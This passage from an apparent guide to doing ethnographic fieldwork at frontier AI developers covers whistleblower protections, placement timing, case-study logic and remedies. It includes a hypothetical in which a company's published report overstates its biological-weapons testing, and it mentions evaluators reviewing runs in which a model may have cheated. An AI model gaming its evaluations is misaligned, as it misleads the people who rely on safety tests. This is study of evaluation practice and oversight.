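| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, paid or unpaid, if EU law governs the relationship | Breaches of the AI Act |
| EU code of practice | Only through the promises of companies that sign | Systemic risks |
| SB 53 | Only an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 |
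| California's general rule | Yes, if the intern is an employee | Violations of law |

No federal law fills the gap. Sayidali and colleagues favour a Senate bill that would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers even when those dangers break no law, and a defence bill amendment that would extend similar protection to contractors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three further bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December, none of which had become law.

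### A test that did not match the report

In a hypothetical case, a sociology student takes a paid internship with a large frontier developer in San Francisco, building software for its evaluation team. The university has approved a study of the team, and the student's colleagues have consented. The company then publishes a report on a new model covered by SB 53, stating that the team tried each task in a biological-weapons test 50 times on the final version of the model and that no attempt succeeded. While fixing a tool, the student opens the logs and finds ten attempts per task, run on a version from three weeks earlier.

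If the model succeeded in 5% of attempts, the team would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one success in 50 attempts, but only a 40% chance in 10. The real test therefore gives much weaker reassurance than the published one, even before accounting for the change of version.

There may be an innocent explanation. The other attempts could be in a log that the intern can't see, or whoever wrote the report may have copied a paragraph from the previous one. The intern should write down what the log shows, with the date, and ask the engineer who ran the test. Copying the files to a personal laptop would be a mistake. The company could use the trade secrets exception to California's general rule, found in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, to justify disciplining the intern for it.

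Suppose the engineer replies, in confidence, that the team ran out of time and the team lead knew. The intern has promised colleagues not to identify them, and that promise covers the engineer's explanation. It doesn't cover the logs, which the intern read while doing an employee's job, so the intern can report the mismatch without repeating what the engineer said.

The intern also owes the company a chance to correct the report, which might take an afternoon. Telling the team lead about a violation can be legally protected even if the lead already knows. In the case of a nightclub worker who was fired after complaining to the owner about unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court held that the law protects a disclosure even when the employer already knew about the violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for covered employees, with monthly updates. But if only four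 people had opened that log, the company could easily guess who had used the channel.

The intern's duties to the university may conflict with the contract. Ethics boards normally expect to hear about unexpected problems that could harm participants, and the engineer is now at some risk. The intern's supervisor will want to know too. The Californian rules don't protect disclosures to either the board or the supervisor, so unless the agreement names them, the intern can safely tell them only that a problem has come up. The intern would do better to speak to an independent lawyer first, because federal trade-secret law allows disclosure to a lawyer for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation. The intern also can't present the figure of 50 attempts as true in a thesis.

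If the company won't correct the report, the public's claim becomes stronger than the company's. People outside are relying on a test that did not happen as described, and the published statement may violate SB 53. Any defence that the mistake was honest weakens once the intern has pointed it out. The intern needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, not proof, before going to the Attorney General. If the company also sells the model in Europe, the intern could report anonymously to the AI Office, though without the Directive's protection from retaliation.

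Reporting to the Attorney General would not give the intern the right to publish. If the agreement lets the company check the thesis only for secrets, the intern could still write that the team ran fewer attempts than it reported, without describing the tasks. A company with a veto could remove the episode, and the intern would have to decide whether an honest thesis about the team was still possible.

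Protecting the engineer is the hardest part of the case. The intern can keep the conversation out of the report, but investigators will find the engineer's name in the logs. A consent form that warned of this at the start would have let the engineer decide how much to say. Without one, the intern should tell the engineer before reporting to the authorities, unless there is a real danger that someone would alter the logs.

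## What a short placement at one site can support

An intern who is free to publish still has to decide how much twelve weeks with one team can prove. In papers from short placements, researchers usually acknowledge that their study was brief and limited to a single site. That caveat covers several problems with different causes, and more time would solve only some of them.

### Which limits a longer stay would cure

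Some limits come from the length of the placement. If a team skips a check once in twelve weeks, the intern can't tell whether this was a lapse or a habit. Colleagues may also still be on their best behaviour when the intern leaves. A longer stay helps with both problems, but it also gives the intern more time to adopt the team's view of itself.

The dates of a placement can cause a separate problem. Two interns who each stay twelve weeks can come away with different accounts of the same team if one arrives before a release and the other just after it. A stay that covers the whole release cycle would solve this, and so would a short stay at a better time.

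A longer placement does less to reduce the limits set by the assigned project, because the supervisor still chooses it. An intern who wants to change projects partway through is better off getting the supervisor's agreement before the placement starts.

Fieldworkers cannot learn from a single site how common its practices are elsewhere, however long they stay. Latour spent 21 months in one laboratory at the Salk Institute, and even in ten years there he would not have learned how often other laboratories worked the same way.

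Fieldworkers often discover what they should have asked while they are writing up, after the company has closed their accounts. A longer stay only postpones this loss of access. Fieldworkers can reduce the problem by analysing their notes early, keeping the last two weeks free to check doubtful points, and getting written permission to send a few questions later.

METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was about as long as an internship. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed roughly 15 employees, without unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that, midway through, Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities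 and safety. Another 11 weeks would have allowed more interviews, but METR would still have needed Anthropic's agreement to do the check.

### The chance of seeing a whole evaluation

Suppose a major pre-release evaluation lasts *w* weeks, a new one starts every *T* weeks, and a placement lasts *L* weeks. The intern sees a whole evaluation only if it starts in the first *L* − *w* weeks of the placement, which leaves enough time for it to finish. If the placement begins at a random point in the cycle, the probability of this is (*L* − *w*)/*T*.

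The formula holds for *L* between *w* and *T* + *w*. A placement shorter than *w* can't contain a whole evaluation, and one longer than *T* + *w* always contains at least one. With four-week evaluations, the chances are as follows.

| Length of placement | New evaluation every 13 weeks | New evaluation every 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 15% | 8% |
| 12 weeks | 62% | 31% |
| 26 weeks | 100% | 85% |
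| 30 weeks | 100% | 100% |

A twelve-week intern at a company with a 26-week cycle has a 31% chance of seeing a whole evaluation, a 31% chance of seeing only part of one, and a 38% chance of seeing none. To be sure of seeing two whole evaluations to compare, the intern would have to stay 56 weeks.

Seeing only part of an evaluation can mislead a fieldworker. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff first adjust a model's tools and settings on a small set of tasks, then launch six runs of every task in a larger set. The process takes at least one to two weeks, although the roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people review runs in which the model may have cheated. An intern who arrived for the second half would see people arguing about cheating but not how they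 chose the settings, even though the settings may have affected the score more.

With a two-week evaluation, the twelve-week intern's chances rise to 38% on the 26-week cycle and 77% on the 13-week one. Both cycles are realistic. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes summaries of pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, just under 13 weeks later. METR's two reviews of what Anthropic's risk reports said about automated research came out on 8 May and 5 November, 26 weeks apart. Publication dates are only a rough guide to when people did the work, and the two models came from different developers.

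The calculation also assumes that evaluations are evenly spaced. If they start alternately 5 and 21 weeks apart, the average is still 13 weeks, but the chance of seeing a whole four-week evaluation in a twelve-week placement falls from 62% to 50%, because some placements include two whole evaluations and more include none.

The random start is the least realistic assumption. Summer interns arrive in June regardless of the company's release schedule, and a busy team lead may not want a newcomer around just before a launch. Timing can also help the researcher. Szymanski, who observed the chatbot team for 70.8 hours, joined as the project was moving from gathering requirements to evaluation and testing. Anyone who can choose their dates should ask the host when the next evaluation is due. If the evaluation is expected to last four weeks, a twelve-week placement that begins four weeks before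 it will still cover all of it if it starts up to four weeks early or late.

### What one case can show

A single well-documented case is enough to establish that a practice exists. One chatbot's developers, for example, trained it on synthetic dialogues that nobody had checked directly. That would remain true even if a survey found no other team doing the same.

A single case can also show how a practice works, because a fieldworker who is present throughout can follow the steps that led to it. The fieldworker can also find an exception to a general claim. For example, the BBC team adjusted its thresholds after seeing the results, which refutes the claim that evaluation teams always fix their thresholds before a test.

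Fieldwork at one site can't show how common a practice is across AI companies. If there are ten frontier developers and a fieldworker finds a practice at one of them, the share of developers with that practice could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. More detailed notes on that one developer can't narrow the range. A claim about what AI companies tend to do therefore needs evidence from other companies, even after a year of excellent fieldwork at one.

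The sociologist Mario Small argues in *How many cases do I need?* (2009) that field researchers often answer criticism from survey researchers by imitating surveys, for instance by picking a neighbourhood whose census figures are close to average. That neighbourhood still can't represent the rest, because it may be unusual in ways the census doesn't measure. Small would have ethnographers claim that whether one thing follows another depends on a third, rather than that most places of a certain type have some feature.

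An intern might notice that evaluators write down their doubts about a test when someone outside the team will read the record, and otherwise raise them only in conversation. The intern can't tell from one site how many teams do this, but can propose that outside readers affect what a team records, explain how, and give other researchers a claim to test.

Small also recommends treating interviews as a sequence of cases, in which the researcher uses what they learn from one person to decide whom to interview next and what to ask. An intern could do the same with decisions. If the first two disputed scores fit the idea about outside readers, the intern should look for a third that might not, such as a dispute that an outsider would read about but that embarrassed someone senior.

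### When the site was chosen for convenience

An obvious objection is that the intern ended up at the site because the company was hiring or a supervisor knew someone there, not for any scientific reason. Seawright and Gerring, in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, point out that random selection isn't usually a good alternative when a study can cover only a few cases. They recommend choosing cases deliberately, for what each can contribute to the argument. A researcher who takes the only site on offer has selected it neither at random nor for what it can contribute.

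Small's position holds up against most of this objection, because a claim about how something works requires variation but not a typical site. If outsiders read every record at the convenient site, the intern can't find out what people write when nobody outside will see it. If outsiders read only some records, the intern can compare those with the rest, and it matters less how the intern got the job.

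The sociologist Michael Burawoy took another approach, the extended case method. *The Extended Case Method in Practice* (Wadham, 2012) describes how a researcher brings an existing theory to a case and looks for anomalies, or events the theory does not predict. The researcher then revises the theory to account for them and traces how outside forces affect what happens at the site.

An intern at a frontier developer could start with a theory from Ali and colleagues' study of ethics staff: people with no formal power over a launch must rely on persuasion, and the launch date usually takes priority over their concerns. Suppose the intern then sees a junior evaluator delay a release by pointing out that the model may have crossed a threshold the company has published. The theory would need a new condition, that people without formal power may be able to delay a launch when they can cite a public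 promise by the company. The intern would then have to look outside the team, perhaps at regulators or investors, to explain why the company made the promise and feared breaking it.

Choosing a site for convenience weakens Burawoy's method more than Small's. Almost any site will contradict some theory about organisations, so an intern who chooses the theory after the placement can always find one to revise. An anomaly is more convincing if the intern wrote down beforehand which theory the fieldwork would examine and what would count against it. Even then, the intern has shown that the theory needs a condition but hasn't learned how often that condition applies.

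A site chosen for convenience can sometimes support a wider claim, if the claim seemed unlikely to hold there. Levy, in *Case Studies*, discusses such "least likely" cases. If the claim holds in one, it probably holds in easier cases too, which Levy calls the Sinatra inference, after the line about making it in New York. A team that volunteers to host an ethnographer probably thinks its work is in good order. If even that team drops a safety check to meet a deadline, there is reason to suspect that less confident teams do so too. Finding that the host team is careful gives no similar reason to think other teams are. The argument assumes that careful teams are the ones that volunteer, so it would fail for a company that let an ethnographer in after a scandal.

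### Which findings go out of date

The models a study describes may be obsolete by the time it comes out. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Szymanski and colleagues finished their fieldwork in August 2025 and presented the paper in March 2026, which is quick for an ethnography. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow almost fourfold in those seven months and about a hundredfold in the two years a book might take.

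Findings about tools and tasks become outdated fastest. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks for measuring time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already acknowledged that the set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and by 8 May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A fieldworker who watched people use those tasks in February could have written an accurate account of a test that, by May, METR no longer trusted for the strongest models.

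Thresholds can become outdated almost as quickly. Anthropic's policy from July 2026 included a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined roughly as progress at twice the earlier pace for reasons plausibly attributable to AI. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that the company had apparently already crossed it. Cotra works at METR, but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic or see the unredacted version. An ethnography of how staff prepared for the threshold would have had to be published within about four months to appear before that argument started.

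The disagreement is a more durable subject. Somebody at Anthropic had to decide that "may imminently meet" was the right way to describe uncertain evidence, and somebody had earlier chosen "inconclusive" for the influence-campaign result. A study of who makes such decisions, and what a team does with a result that could be read two ways, would still be useful after the company replaced both the test and the threshold.

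Findings about incentives and authority may also last, because pay, promotion and the right to delay a launch usually change more slowly than models do. Forsythe's engineers in the 1980s and the chatbot's developers in 2025 worked with almost completely different technology, but both believed they could acquire an expert's judgement by talking to experts, and that belief was convenient for both groups.

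Findings about a team's authority may last, but a stronger claim isn't justified. A reorganisation can quickly take that authority away, and a new law can give a team some. If AI agents take over the testing, people may no longer meet to argue about scores. A fieldworker should therefore state the conditions behind a finding, including which model the team was testing and who could stop the release. If the company's review is fast enough, it also makes sense to publish a short dated note on the tools soon after leaving and save the slower analysis of authority for the longer paper.

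### How safety researchers regard this kind of evidence

A fieldworker also needs readers who will accept a study of one team as evidence. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17 to learn how researchers in AI safety and ethics value research with human participants. They recruited survey respondents mainly through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. Of the respondents, 32 did mainly technical work and 26 sociotechnical work, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. The other 35 worked on governance (25) or normative questions (10).

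Across the disciplines, people valued research with participants more than they practised it, and they were keener to do field studies than laboratory studies. Sociotechnical researchers both did and wanted to do more research with participants than technical researchers. Technical researchers also collaborated least with other disciplines.

The survey asked participants to rate methods for studying four risks. Some methods involved people, such as testing an intervention with users, and some did not, such as building an automated benchmark. For serious, current risks, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher on average, and technical researchers rated them 0.42 points higher. Both groups' preference weakened for milder or more distant risks. For a risk that was both mild and distant, the statistical model's estimates add up to almost no preference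 among sociotechnical researchers and a slight preference among technical researchers for methods without people.

Some of the technical researchers interviewed knew little about qualitative methods, and one thought qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers. Others had better-founded complaints, for example that existing experiments with users were badly controlled. A sociotechnical researcher replied that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" with good questions and careful work. Ten people can be enough to learn how a practice works, but not how common it is.

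Researchers rated lack of time as the biggest barrier (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by funding (2.3) and finding participants (1.8). One interviewee had fully planned a $300,000 study but lost the grant for it, while another said a computational paper costs under $1,000. A third thought fieldwork might take ten times as long and yield a smaller study. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods as a bigger barrier (1.9) than sociotechnical researchers did (0.87). Some interviewees' supervisors discouraged them from working with people at all. Given these barriers, a paid internship at one company can be the only fieldwork a student has the time and money for.

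Bo and colleagues caution that people who volunteered for an interview were probably already interested in research with participants, so the most sceptical may be missing. Industry researchers were also underrepresented. They infer that the real divide between disciplines is wider than the one they measured, which is plausible but goes beyond their data. Their questions were about research into how AI affects people, and someone who wants more studies of chatbot users may still not want an ethnographer observing them at work.

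### Remedies

A return visit is the best remedy for bad timing, because the fieldworker can go back for the evaluation they missed. They can also ask questions that arose during writing. But any change they find is difficult to interpret. Burawoy's *Revisits* lists four reasons why a later account of a site may differ from an earlier one: the observer's relationship with the participants has changed, the observer has brought a different theory, the site has changed from within, or outside forces have changed it.

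Burawoy had come across the problem by accident. In the 1970s he took a job as a machine operator in an engine factory near Chicago, then realised that the sociologist Donald Roy had worked and done fieldwork in the same plant thirty years earlier. A former intern who returns to an evaluation team after one year may face all four kinds of change at once. The intern is now an outsider and has read more sociology, the team has a new manager, and the models' time horizons have grown about tenfold, at the current rate measured by METR. These changes are easier to tell apart if the intern follows the same kind of decision on both visits and rereads the old notes before going back.

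A second site helps test whether a finding is peculiar to the first. It is most useful if it differs in the condition that seems to matter, for instance if no outsider reads the team's records there. A second company found through the same friend may be too similar to add much. Splitting the available time also lowers the chance of seeing a whole evaluation. If a four-week evaluation runs every 26 weeks, two six-week visits that start at random have a 15% chance between them of catching a whole one, about half the chance of a single twelve-week stay. If the budget is small, a few interviews at the second site may be better than a second placement.

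If the company lets someone else read the notes, an outside coder can test whether the fieldworker's labels depend on loyalty to the team. Researchers often report how frequently two coders agree, but this rate can make the agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 passages as expressing doubt about a test, but have only three in common. They agree on 86 passages, the three they both marked and the 83 they both left unmarked. Coders who each marked 10 passages at random would agree on about 82. Publishing the disagreements about doubt is more informative.

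Participants can correct errors in a draft, and their objections are often informative. In its pilot assessment of several companies, METR let them comment without giving them control over the report. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies received a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. METR then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

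METR acknowledges in the same report that it relies on good relationships with the companies, a pressure this procedure did not remove. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Dropping weak claims is ordinary caution, but dropping only the unflattering ones biases the report. An ethnographer can guard against this by holding flattering claims to the same standard and logging every change made after participants saw the draft. If a participant still disagrees with a passage, the ethnographer can print the objection beside it.

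The easiest remedy is to state plainly what the researcher did not see. METR includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. A fieldworker also needs to list, as far as they know, what they never saw. For example, an intern might write that they attended 31 of the team's 44 meetings about evaluations during the placement, but none of the four with the company's lawyers. Readers would then know that the account of how the team argued over scores draws on most of its meetings, and that the intern has no first-hand evidence of what the lawyers advised.
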